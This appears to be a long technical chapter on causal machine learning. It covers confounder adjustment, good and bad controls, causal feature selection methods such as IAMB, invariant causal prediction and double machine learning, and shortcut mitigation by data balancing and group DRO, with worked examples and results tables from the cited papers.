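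Adding Z as an input to a deep network doesn't reliably have this effect. A large network can reproduce Z's contribution on the training examples from the image alone, so the training error doesn't determine how much of the prediction comes from the image and how much from Z. The two contributions are even harder to separate when X and Z are dependent. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated effect of X is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the model's avoidable prediction error, where ρ is the strongest correlation between any function of X and any function of Z. The multiplier is about 2 when ρ is 0.7 and about 50 when it is 0.99. If the image determines Z, ρ is 1 and the two effects can't be separated using the data.

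They solve this by refitting only the last layer, which is linear. They train a network without Z on part of the data, remove its last layer and use the outputs of the remaining layers as fixed features. They then fit a new last layer on the rest of the data. This layer takes both the features and Z as inputs, with a ridge penalty on the feature weights. Finally, they swap the roles of the parts, repeat the process and average the resulting models, a procedure called *cross-fitting*. The new layer needs separate data because features already fitted to the same outcomes would bias its weights.

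They tested this on simulated images with three areas of varying brightness. Z affected two of the areas. The target depended directly on Z, on one of those two areas and on the third area. The other area affected by Z contained information about Z but had no effect on the target. An ordinary network's estimate of the image's effect on the target stayed biased however many images it was trained on, and the bias was larger when Z had a stronger effect. With the refit, the error kept shrinking as the number of images grew, however strong Z's effect was.

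Two further simulations show that the method can fail. When Z had a wave-shaped effect and the researchers controlled for it with a straight line, the bias in the image effect grew with more data, because the network learned the leftover curve from the image. Controlling for a noisy measurement of Z removes only part of the bias, and more data doesn't remove the rest. In the X, Y, Z example, controlling for a measurement of Z with noise of variance 1 gives X a weight of 1.33, compared with the correct weight of 1 and a weight of 1.5 without any control.

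### Which value of the confounder to use for a prediction

After training a model with a control variable Z, a designer still has to decide how to handle Z for a new case. The designer can use the actual value of Z or average the predictions over the distribution of Z, as in the formula for P(Y | do(X = x)). In the example, averaging gives a prediction that depends only on X, with the correct weight of 1. The table compares the mean squared errors of the possible rules. In the last column, X is independent of Z, and Z no longer affects Y.

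| Rule | Training domain | X set independently of Z | Z also has no effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control for Z, use its actual value: X + Z | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete Z: 1.5X | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Control for Z, then average over it: X | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Using the actual value of Z is best as long as Z keeps its effect on the target. If that effect disappears, the model that uses Z does worse than the one trained without it. Averaging protects against this, but it has the highest error in the training domain.

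The brain-scan experiment by Pfeuffer and colleagues resembles the last column. They predicted high alcohol consumption from scans in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and resampled the training data to create a strong link between drinking and age that was absent from the test data. An ordinary network trained on balanced data scored an AUC of 0.702 on the test data. The next table shows the results after training on the data with the link. For methods that used age to make predictions, the researchers averaged over age.

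| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.614 |
| Network with age as an extra input | 0.612 |
| Regress age out of the predictions | 0.614 |
| Regress age out of the features, then refit the last layer | 0.624 |
| Erase linear information about age from the features, then refit | 0.642 |
| Refit the last layer on groups balanced by age and drinking | 0.672 |
| Refit with age as a control, same data for both steps | 0.635 |
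| Refit with age as a control, three-way cross-fitting | 0.686 |

When the cross-fitted model used each person's actual age, its AUC was 0.560, lower than the ordinary network's. The control variable had separated the effect of age from that of the image, but the model then added the age effect back to its predictions for people in whom that effect no longer held.

The advantage of the refit is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. Three-way cross-fitting averages three networks, and on balanced data this alone raised the AUC from 0.702 to 0.710. Refitting on balanced groups performed almost as well, though it required dividing age into bands, which becomes impractical with many confounders. Because the resampling made sex the main signal for the network to find, the experiment shows that the method can remove a link with age while keeping one with sex, but it provides little evidence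 about whether the network found signs of drinking.

### When the confounder is already an input

Keeping a confounder among the inputs doesn't guarantee that a model will use it correctly. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, simulated a factory in which batch size affects both the number of workers and energy consumption, but the number of workers has no effect on energy consumption. Models trained on all the variables, including batch size, still gave substantial importance to the number of workers.

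He compared them with models that predicted each variable only from its parents in the true causal graph. He trained each model on 8,000 simulated batches. One test used new batches from the same process, and the other measured how well the models predicted the energy each batch would need if its size were 300 units. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of total energy consumption.

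| Model type | New batches: all variables | New batches: causal graph | Size set to 300: all variables | Size set to 300: causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.74 | 9.50 | 41.47 | 6.19 |
| Additive curves | 0.22 | 0.15 | 10.22 | 0.41 |
| Random forest | 7.81 | 7.64 | 8.66 | 0.68 |
| Boosted trees | 3.43 | 3.55 | 11.50 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 2.01 | 12.64 | 42.26 | 0.60 |
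| Symbolic regression | 0.75 | 0.14 | 42.35 | 0.34 |

The linear regression with all variables was far more accurate on new batches than the one restricted to the causal parents of energy consumption, even though in theory the number of workers adds no information once a model has those parents. The number of workers probably stood in for a curved effect of batch size that a straight line couldn't represent. Controlling for a wave with a straight line has the same weakness. A variable that isn't a cause can therefore be useful to a model that is too simple to fit the effects of the causes.

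The what-if comparison also favoured the causal models because they recalculated the variables that depend on batch size, while the other models kept the old number of workers for batches of a new size. The large gap therefore combines the harm from relying on the number of workers with the harm from using outdated values. The result also depends on the designer knowing the true graph. On four other simulated datasets, the causal models again did better on what-if questions, but every model had a median error above 100%, which is the error from predicting zero for every case on the same scale.

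### Regularisation against hidden confounders

Designers can't adjust for a confounder they haven't measured, but Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, argues that a stronger penalty on the weights can sometimes reduce its influence. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of many features plus an error term E, and a hidden confounder makes E correlate with the features. With unlimited data, ordinary regression then learns:

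true weights + (covariance matrix of the features)⁻¹ × (covariances of the features with E)

The extra term has the same form as the error from overfitting a small sample, in which features and noise correlate by chance. Penalties such as ridge reduce the overfitting error, so they may also reduce the error from confounding. Janzing proves that the two errors follow the same distribution if the features and E are random mixtures of the same independent hidden sources, with suitably matched numbers and distributions.

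The argument depends on the confounding having a random direction. If the model in the opening example omits Z, a ridge penalty of λ changes the weight on X to 3/(2 + λ), so a penalty of 1 happens to give the correct weight of 1. But if Z lowered Y instead of raising it, the weight without a penalty would be 0.5, and any penalty would move it further from 1. With many features and confounding in random directions, the bias tends to make the weights too large overall, so shrinking them helps on average.

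Cross-validation, the usual way to choose the penalty, doesn't work here because it minimises in-domain error, and using confounded correlations lowers that error. Janzing instead estimates the strength of confounding from the pattern of the learned weights and uses that estimate to choose how much to shrink them. In simulations with 30 features and 1,000 cases, he counted a run as a success if its weights were clearly closer to the true weights than both the unpenalised weights and weights of zero. Ridge regression succeeded in 69% of runs with his method and 8% with cross-validation.

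Janzing also tested the method on real data about red wine, predicting taste from the ingredients after leaving out alcohol, the most important one. His method reduced the relative error in the remaining weights from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and to 0.35 with lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights. The test assumes that the weights from the full data are the true causal ones. Janzing asks readers not to quote his conclusion without its strong assumptions and doesn't present it as a solution to hidden confounding.

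This seems to contradict Bombari and Mondelli, who found that a ridge penalty makes a model rely more on a shortcut. The results differ because the inputs in their setting include the relevant cause, so only the penalty makes the weights wrong. In Janzing's setting a cause is missing, so the weights are wrong even without a penalty. A designer who doesn't know which situation applies can't tell whether a stronger penalty will help.

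### Adjusting new data as well as training data

The refit by Pfeuffer and colleagues needs Z only for training if the designer averages over Z afterwards. Predicting from effects also requires adjusting new patients' features, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did for age when detecting Parkinson's disease.

Suppose a movement feature D is Y + Z + noise, where disease severity Y, age Z and the noise each have variance 1. If Z is subtracted from D in the training data, the best prediction of Y is half of the adjusted feature. If new patients' features get the same adjustment, the error is 0.5 however age and disease correlate among them. Without that adjustment, the error is 0.75 − 0.5c, where c is the correlation between Y and Z among the new patients. The error is then 0.35 at a correlation of 0.8, better than with the adjustment, but 1.15 at −0.8, worse than predicting the average severity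 for everyone.

A developer who tests only on data like the training set would therefore conclude that adjusting new patients' features does harm. Chaibub Neto and colleagues derive the general version of this result and find the same pattern in simulations with test correlations from 0.8 to −0.8. In their Parkinson's data, every adjustment lowered accuracy when age and disease were related as in training, because age had been adding predictive information. They also criticise the common practice of balancing the test data by age, which can show how accurate a stable model could be but doesn't make the model stable, since real patients won't arrive in balanced groups.

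### Which variables to adjust for

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses 18 small causal graphs to show when adding a variable to a regression helps or harms the estimate of the effect of X on Y. A good set of controls blocks every non-causal path between X and Y, leaves the causal paths open and opens no new non-causal ones.

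The standard good control is a common cause of X and Y. A variable that is not a common cause can also be a good control if it lies on the path from a hidden confounder to X or Y, because controlling for it blocks that path. Controlling for a variable that affects only Y causes no bias and usually makes the estimate more precise.

Mediators are bad controls when estimating the total effect of X. In the heart attack graph, smoking acts entirely through narrowed arteries, so adjusting for the state of the arteries would make smoking look harmless. Near copies of X cause a similar problem. *Glyph* (2026), a system that searches clinical data for associations between medical concepts and outcomes, adjusts each association for measured confounders. When it tested ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, the researchers did not adjust for a broader concept that included ascites.

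Effects of the target are also bad controls, even though they can be among the best predictors available. In the earlier example with a downstream variable D, adding D cut the prediction error from 1 to 0.2, but it also cut the weight on X from 1, its true effect, to 0.2.

Colliders are harder to recognise. Babies of mothers who smoke have a higher death rate overall, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers have the lower rate. Cinelli and colleagues explain that smoking and other dangers, such as birth defects, reduce birth weight. A small baby whose mother didn't smoke is more likely to be small for another reason, and some of those reasons are deadlier. Adjusting for birth weight creates this misleading comparison.

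A collider can precede X, so adjusting for everything recorded before X can introduce bias. Suppose one hidden variable affects Z and X, and another affects Z and Y. X and Y are then unconfounded, but adjusting for Z links the two hidden variables and biases the estimate of X's effect on Y. If Z also affects Y, the estimate is biased with or without the adjustment, and the graph alone can't show which bias is larger.

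Adjustment can also increase an existing bias. If Z affects only X, and a hidden confounder affects X and Y, adjusting for Z removes harmless variation in X and leaves the confounded part. In a linear model with every variable scaled to variance 1, the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the effect of Z on X, so an effect of 0.8 nearly triples the bias.

Software can apply these rules to any causal graph, but the data may not be enough to determine which graph is correct. In the X, Y, Z example with normally distributed noise, we can reverse the arrow between X and Z by giving X a variance of 2 and setting Z to X/2 plus noise of variance 0.5. Y is still X plus Z plus noise. Every variance and correlation is the same as before, so both models learn the same weights as before. But Z is now a mediator, and raising X by one unit raises Y by 1.5, which is the weight X gets in the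 model without Z.

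## Algorithms that select causal features

Two causal graphs can imply the same correlations, so an algorithm needs more than a single table of data to identify causes. Some algorithms compare several domains, some start from an expert's causal graph, and some assume that the target affects none of the features. A large family of algorithms uses none of this information and usually selects effects of the target as well as causes.

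### The Markov boundary

That set is the *Markov boundary*, the smallest set of variables that makes all other variables useless for predicting the target. In a causal graph it normally consists of the target's parents, its children (the variables it directly causes) and the children's other parents. In the heart attack graph, the boundary is blocked blood flow, cardiac enzymes, hospital admission and broken leg. Smoking, narrowed arteries and cough add nothing once the model includes blocked blood flow, and the laboratory result adds nothing beyond the enzymes it measures. A broken leg belongs to the boundary because it is another possible explanation for the admission.

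Suppose D in the earlier example, where X causes the target Y and Y causes D, has a second cause, W. W has variance 1 and is independent of X, and D is now Y plus W plus noise of variance 0.25. As before, X and the noise in Y have variance 1, so a model that uses only X has a mean squared error of 1. Adding W changes nothing, because W is independent of Y. Adding D instead lowers the error to 0.56, and adding both lowers it to 0.2, because the model can subtract W from D to get a cleaner measurement of Y:

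prediction = 0.2X + 0.8(D − W)

W gets a weight of −0.8 although it neither affects the target nor correlates with it.

The Markov boundary of Y is, almost by definition, the best set of features for predicting Y in a fixed distribution. If B is the boundary and R is the remaining features, then P(Y | B, R) = P(Y | B), so with enough data and a flexible model, training on B alone leads to the same predictions as training on every feature. If a member of B is removed, the equation no longer holds and the model loses information about Y.

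This argument doesn't involve causes, and *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) shows that ordinary methods, which rank features by the information they share with the target, also aim to find the Markov boundary. Much of the literature still calls the search for a Markov boundary "causal feature selection". The name fits when the target can't cause any of the features, as when hard drive failures are predicted from earlier readings, an example given in *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2019). Even then, a feature can enter the boundary because it shares a hidden cause with the target. If nobody recorded smoking, the arteries or the blood flow, cough would be in the boundary of heart attack.

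### Finding the boundary with IAMB

Tsamardinos and Aliferis published the *incremental association Markov boundary* algorithm (IAMB) in 2003. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based Feature Selection*, describe its two phases:

1. **Grow.** Start with an empty set. Find the feature most strongly associated with the target given the features already in the set, and add it if a statistical test shows that the association isn't zero. Repeat until no remaining feature passes the test.
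2. **Shrink.** Test each selected feature again, given all the other selected features, and remove it if it is now independent of the target.

Adding a summary score R to the example, equal to X plus D plus noise of variance 0.25, shows why the second phase is necessary. R is outside the boundary because it only repeats information from X and D. The table shows the error after adding each candidate to the features already selected. In a linear example like this, the candidate with the lowest error also has the strongest association.

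| Already selected | Add X | Add D | Add W | Add R | IAMB adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.77 | 2.00 | 0.62 | R |
| R | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.36 | – | W |
| R, W | 0.33 | 0.21 | – | – | D |
| R, W, D | 0.20 | – | – | – | X |

R enters first because it combines two sources of information. W, which was useless alone, enters next because it helps to interpret R. In the shrink phase, IAMB removes R because R is independent of Y given X, D and W. It keeps the others because removing any of them would raise the error.

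The only cause of the target enters last, when it lowers the error by less than 0.01. With 100 cases, a standard test at the 5% level would miss it slightly more than half the time. The shrink phase would then usually keep R as a substitute, and the selected set would contain no causes.

IAMB runs few tests, but each needs many cases because it conditions on the whole current set of selected features. With yes-or-no features, the number of combinations doubles with every feature selected. One rule of thumb requires an average of five cases per combination. If the set already has ten features, testing another against a yes-or-no target involves 4,096 combinations and so requires 20,480 cases. Later algorithms, such as MMMB and HITON-MB, first look for parents and children by conditioning on small subsets of the candidates, then look for the children's other parents. Yu and colleagues explain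 that these algorithms need less data but become slow when the selected set is large.

The standard guarantees assume *causal sufficiency*, meaning that the data include every common cause of two or more recorded variables. They also assume *faithfulness*, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails if two effects cancel exactly or if two features are copies of each other. Once one copy is in the set, the other adds nothing, so IAMB keeps whichever it picks first, even if only the other is a cause. Either choice gives a valid Markov boundary. The TIE* algorithm can list all the boundaries, but it is slow when there are many.

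### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use differences between domains to separate causes from effects. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, relies on the fact that if a shift changes other variables but not the process that produces the target, the distribution of the target given all of its causal parents stays the same. This property is called *invariance*. The method has three steps:

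1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in all domains.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at significance level α.
3. Return the features that appear in all of the accepted subsets.

The original example, without W, now has two domains. The first keeps the earlier variances, 1 for X and 0.25 for the noise in D. In the second, both variances are 4. In both domains, Y is X plus noise of variance 1. The table shows the best linear prediction of Y from each subset of variables, with its mean squared error.

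| Subset | First domain | Second domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 (error 2) | 0 (error 5) | Reject |
| X | X (error 1) | X (error 1) | Accept |
| D | 0.89D (error 0.22) | 0.56D (error 2.22) | Reject |
| X and D | 0.2X + 0.8D (error 0.2) | 0.8X + 0.2D (error 0.8) | Reject |

The method returns X. It would still return X if the noise in D were the same in both domains, because X and D together would also pass the test, but D would not be in every accepted subset. If only the noise in D changed, the target would have the same distribution in both domains, so the empty subset would pass and the method would return nothing. The method can identify a cause only if the causes vary between domains.

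The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every feature it returns is a causal parent. The set of true parents is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test accepts this set, the intersection of all accepted subsets, which the method returns, contains only true parents. The guarantee depends only on the test of the true set, so the method needs no correction for testing thousands of other subsets. Errors on those subsets can exclude a true parent from the result, but they can't add a false one as long as the true set is accepted.

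Peters and colleagues either predict each domain with a regression fitted to the others and check its accuracy, or fit one regression to the pooled data and compare the mean and variance of its errors across domains. The user doesn't need to know which variables shifted. With unlimited data, extra domains can only add to the causes the method identifies, and in linear models with normally distributed noise, one extra domain is enough to identify every cause if the noise in every feature changes at random.

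A designer can create domains from one dataset by splitting it on a variable that the target doesn't affect. The researchers split data on 4,739 American school pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college to find what causes a pupil to get a degree. They tested 8,192 subsets of the pupils' attributes and accepted 1,565. At the 90% confidence level, only two attributes had a clear effect: a pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree. The analysis assumes that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree, which is debatable, since living near a college can make it cheaper to attend.

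The number of subsets doubles with each feature, so 20 features have about a million subsets and 30 have about a billion. If the empty subset passes, the search can stop. Otherwise, the user can limit the size of the subsets or first select promising features by ordinary regression. If that first step keeps all the true parents with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

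*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that avoids the exponential search when the target depends on a short list of yes-or-no rules, all of which must hold. The algorithm adds one rule at a time. It skips a rule if the target rate among the cases the rule would settle differs across domains, and it stops once the target rate among the undecided cases is the same in every domain. It runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee holds only if the target depends on such a list of rules.

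### How often invariant prediction finds causes

Peters and colleagues simulated 100 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. With α set to 5%, invariant causal prediction kept the rate of false selections at or below that level, while every alternative had an error rate of 40% or more in some scenarios. However, it was the best method for finding the complete set of parents in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers the direction of arrows from noise that isn't normally distributed.

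They also tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The normal yeast formed one domain and the altered strains the other. To check a predicted effect of gene A on gene B, they kept the strain without gene A out of the analysis, then counted the prediction as correct if gene B's activity in that strain was in the top or bottom 1% of its normal range.

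The method found eight effects that could be checked against the data, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and none of the four other methods got more than two of its top eight right. Eight is a small sample, and the result depended on a strict requirement that the model fit the data well. With a looser requirement, the method found 21 effects, of which nine were correct. To make the search feasible, the researchers preselected ten candidate causes per gene and tested subsets of at most three, so the experiment doesn't test the full procedure.

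The guarantee can fail if the test assumes the wrong kind of relationship. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) gives an example in which the target is X + 0.5X² plus noise, and a downstream variable D is X² plus the target's noise plus noise of its own with the same variance. A linear regression on X alone omits the X² term, so its errors change when X shifts. Adding D supplies that term, and the best linear prediction becomes X + 0.5D. Its error is half the difference between the two noise terms, which has the same distribution in every domain. The linear test therefore accepts only X and D together, and the method wrongly returns D as a cause. This happens only if the coefficients match exactly, but every useful test of conditional independence assumes something about the form of the relationship.

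A hidden confounder or a shift that acts directly on the target can make every subset fail the invariance test. Peters and colleagues then return no features, while *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) returns all of them, following the convention for an intersection of no sets. When the assumptions are true, the guarantee holds under both conventions, because rejecting every subset includes wrongly rejecting the true parents, which happens with probability at most α. When the assumptions are false, returning no features is much safer for a designer who uses the result to choose inputs.

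### When two features are nearly interchangeable

Invariant causal prediction can also return an empty set because too many subsets pass. Suppose X₁ is the only cause of Y, and X₂ is X₁ plus noise of variance 0.01. X₁ has variance 1 in the first domain and 4 in the second, and Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1 in both. X₁ alone passes. The best weight on X₂ alone is 0.990 in the first domain and 0.998 in the second, so X₂ isn't exactly invariant, but a standard test would need almost 90,000 cases from each domain to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. With less data, X₂ alone usually passes too. The two accepted subsets share no features, so their intersection is empty.

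Heinze-Deml and colleagues found this pattern when they looked for causes of national fertility rates, using continents as domains. Their nine features included infant mortality and mortality under the age of five, which are highly correlated. The method accepted three subsets:

- under-five mortality alone
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and income per person

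No feature appears in all three, so the method returned nothing, even though every accepted subset contains a measure of child mortality.

*Defining sets* recover some of this information. A defining set shares at least one feature with every accepted subset, and removing any of its features would break this property. Infant and under-five mortality form one such set. If the assumptions hold, at least one of the two is a causal parent of fertility with probability at least 90%, though the data can't determine which. The analysis also produced six other defining sets, which are less specific because each combines under-five mortality with two economic or social variables.

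When features are interchangeable, an empty result is not evidence that none of them is a cause. A designer who deleted both mortality measures because of such a result would probably remove a cause. Keeping both is safer if they are likely to stay closely related in the new domain.

### Selection from a known graph

A designer who knows the causal graph and which parts of it will change can work with data from a single domain. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) mark the unstable *mechanisms* and build a predictor that doesn't depend on them. A mechanism is the process that sets a variable's value from its causes.

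In one example, a model predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which isn't in the data, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because of the risk of heart disease. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so how well aspirin use predicts cancer depends on the hospital. Removing aspirin from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because how strongly chest pain indicates cancer depends on who is taking aspirin. Only the empty set of features has a stable relationship to cancer.

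Their method, *graph surgery*, instead treats aspirin as if someone had set it from outside, which removes the arrow from smoking to aspirin:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) is proportional to P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

In an invented example, 10% of a clinic's patients have lung cancer. Among patients taking aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it have chest pain. For a patient who takes aspirin and has pain, the formula gives a risk of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. If a hospital gives aspirin mainly to smokers, and 20% of the patients taking it have cancer, an ordinary model trained there would learn a risk of 75%. That risk is correct at that hospital but too high at one that prescribes aspirin regardless of smoking, where the risk is 57%. Surgery still uses the fact that the pain persists despite aspirin, but it discards what aspirin use indicates about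 smoking.

For a general graph, the algorithm intervenes on every variable with an unstable mechanism and tries each possible subset of the remaining features as further evidence. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, checks whether each resulting formula can be calculated from the training data. Of the formulas that pass, the algorithm keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. The number of subsets again doubles with each feature. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the result is always stable if the graph is correct, and that the algorithm fails only when no stable predictor of this type exists. The algorithm can also handle a change in the mechanism that produces the target, which invariant causal prediction assumes does not happen.

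In simulations of the cancer example, ordinary regression did better when prescribing habits were close to those in training, but its error grew quickly as the habits became less similar. The researchers also predicted bicycle rentals in a season left out of training, using a graph they had to guess, and the surgery method had the lowest error in three of eight tests.

The bicycle example suggests how correlated features can cause problems here. Its formula holds the "feels like" temperature fixed while averaging over actual temperatures. The two are normally close, so the average includes combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a freezing day that feels warm. The data contain little information about rentals on such days, so the prediction depends on how the fitted model extrapolates.

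### Double machine learning

When the target can't affect any feature, a regression of the target on all the features can identify causes without a graph or several domains. Soleymani, Raj and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search*, do this with *double machine learning*, which treats each feature in turn as X and all the others as control variables. As in the earlier adjustment for Z, it subtracts from both Y and X whatever the controls predict. It then multiplies the two unexplained parts:

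χ = average of (Y − predicted Y) × (X − predicted X)

If X has a linear direct effect θ on the target, χ equals θ times the variance of the unexplained part of X, so χ is zero when X has no direct effect. The algorithm selects X if its estimate of χ is too far from zero to be explained by chance, with a stricter threshold when there are more features to test. Cross-fitting uses separate data to fit the predictions and to calculate the products. The method can use a lasso penalty even though the penalty makes each prediction slightly wrong, because the resulting error in χ depends roughly on the product of the two prediction errors.

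This requires two regressions per feature for each part of the data, so the running time is polynomial. The features can affect one another nonlinearly and even in cycles, but the method assumes that direct effects on the target are linear, that no hidden variable affects both the target and a feature, and that no feature is downstream of the target. The last assumption is reasonable when the features are genes and the target is a physical trait.

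Without it, the method selects effects as readily as causes. In the example where X causes the target Y and Y causes D, the errors from predicting D and Y from X both contain Y's noise, so χ for D is 1 and the method selects D. In linear models with normally distributed noise, the features with a nonzero χ are the Markov boundary.

Soleymani and colleagues compared their method with 11 others on simulated data that matched its main assumptions. The table shows F1 scores for some of the methods, which are high only if a method finds most of the true parents and selects few other features. PC is a standard algorithm that builds a graph from conditional independence tests.

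| Method | 10 variables | 20 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double machine learning | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Lasso regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| LiNGAM | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| PC | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The advantage over lasso, an ordinary regression method, is small. With 100 observations, lasso did slightly better, at 0.81 against 0.78. Ordinary regression also benefits when nothing is downstream of the target, so that setting may explain most of the advantage over the graph-building methods.

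The researchers also applied the method to hospital data on suspected COVID-19 cases, with infection as the target. The features it selected most often were age, lactic acid in arterial blood, immature white blood cells and a blood gas measurement. The researchers had no medical ground truth and did not present the result as confirmation of their method. Infection can change all of these features except age, so the method may well have selected effects of infection rather than causes, and its output would not show this.

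When features are correlated, less of each one's variance is left unexplained by the others. Only about 1% of the variance of X₁ remains after predicting it from its near copy X₂, so detecting a weak effect takes about 100 times as many cases as it would without the copy. For the strong effect in that example, about 400 cases from the first domain give an even chance of selecting X₁. Invariant causal prediction needed far more cases, almost 90,000 per domain, to rule out X₂ because it does not assume that every feature comes before the target.

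### Experts and language models

All of these methods need a subject expert. For double machine learning, the expert has to confirm that no feature is downstream of the target, which often requires only knowing when each measurement was made. For invariant causal prediction, the expert must judge whether the difference between domains affects the target directly. Graph surgery requires the most knowledge, because the expert must provide a full causal graph and a list of unstable mechanisms.

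An expert can also choose the features without any data or computation. The main drawback is the time it takes, since 30 variables form 435 pairs, and each pair may need a decision about whether one variable directly affects the other. Correlations between features don't distort an expert's judgement the way they distort a statistical test, but they can make it harder to check. If two experts disagree about which of two nearly identical features is the cause, the data will fit both experts' causal graphs almost equally well.

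Data can reveal some mistakes in an expert's graph. In the heart attack graph, for example, a clear correlation between cough and heart attack among people with the same smoking habits would show that an arrow or a common cause is missing. But data can't reveal an error that leaves every implied correlation unchanged, such as the reversed arrow between X and Z in the earlier example. Expert knowledge can also guide an algorithm instead of replacing it. IAMB-IP, a variant of IAMB for datasets with many features but few cases, uses prior knowledge about which features are likely to matter.

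A language model can propose a graph or a list of causes from the variables' names and descriptions, which is much faster than interviewing experts. It is most likely to be right about relationships that many texts describe, such as smoking and heart disease. It has less information about local practice, such as which patients a hospital sends to which scanner, and many shortcuts arise from this kind of detail. Chang and Geng's argument about training also applies, because a model can learn to name the usual cause of a disease from words that often appear together. A fair test would therefore use causal relationships that experiments have established but that could not have been in the model's training data, just as the yeast experiment held back the strains that revealed the answers.

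## Removing shortcuts inside a neural network

Causal feature selection chooses among given variables, but in images and text the shortcut is rarely a separate variable. Suppose an image has two pixels, X + S and X − S, where X is the intended feature and S is the shortcut. Deleting either pixel leaves one that still mixes X and S, but averaging the two gives X alone. To remove the shortcut, the model has to compute a new feature from the whole input. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that causal relationships hold between the objects in the scene rather than between pixels, so it makes little sense to search for causal parents among the pixels.

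Text has the same problem. A model trained on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Of the pairs whose second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. Deleting these words would remove the shortcut, but it would also reverse the meaning of many sentences.

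Sometimes a designer knows the shortcut well enough to edit it out of the input, for example by converting photographs to greyscale when the shortcut is colour. Otherwise, the designer has to change the training. Some methods change how much each training example counts, and others restrict what the network's *representation* can contain. The representation is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input and the last layer turns into a prediction.

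### Balancing the data

Balancing breaks the correlation between the target and a recorded attribute. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men in its training data, along with 71,629 women and 66,874 men with other hair colours. If the target is blond hair and the shortcut is sex, these are the four groups. Reweighting gives each group the same total influence by minimising the average of the group averages:

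(1/G) × the sum over groups g of (1/n_g) × the sum over examples i in g of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here G is the number of groups and n_g is the number of examples in group g. With this weighting, a photograph of a blond man counts about 52 times as much as one of a woman with another hair colour. Subsampling instead discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. In CelebA, that leaves 5,548 of 162,770 photographs, or 3.4%.

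Reweighting and subsampling have the same aim, but they can give different results when a network is large enough to memorise its training data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, explain this with logistic regression. Long training without regularisation approaches the max-margin solution, which reweighting the examples doesn't change. Subsampling can change it by removing examples that determine the boundary. In experiments with deep networks, weak regularisation and no early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 points with subsampling.

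### Training on the worst group

Equal weights can be the wrong ones if some groups are harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or *group DRO*, minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over the network's parameters: the largest group average of ℓ(f(x), y)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, do this by adjusting the group weights during training:

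1. Give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw an example, calculate its loss and increase its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Update the network with a step proportional to the group's weight, then return to step 2.

The network needs the group labels only during training. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

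On its own, this objective did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. Both networks had memorised almost every training photograph, so there was almost no training loss left to reduce in any group. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on the weights 1,000 times stronger than usual, so that neither network could memorise the data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 2.3 points lower with group DRO, at 93.5% compared with 95.8%.

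A strong penalty helps group DRO but harms ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it cut the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%. This fits Bombari and Mondelli's result that a ridge penalty makes a model rely more on a shortcut. If the network can't memorise the exceptions, ordinary training leaves them misclassified, while group DRO has to find a rule that also works for them.

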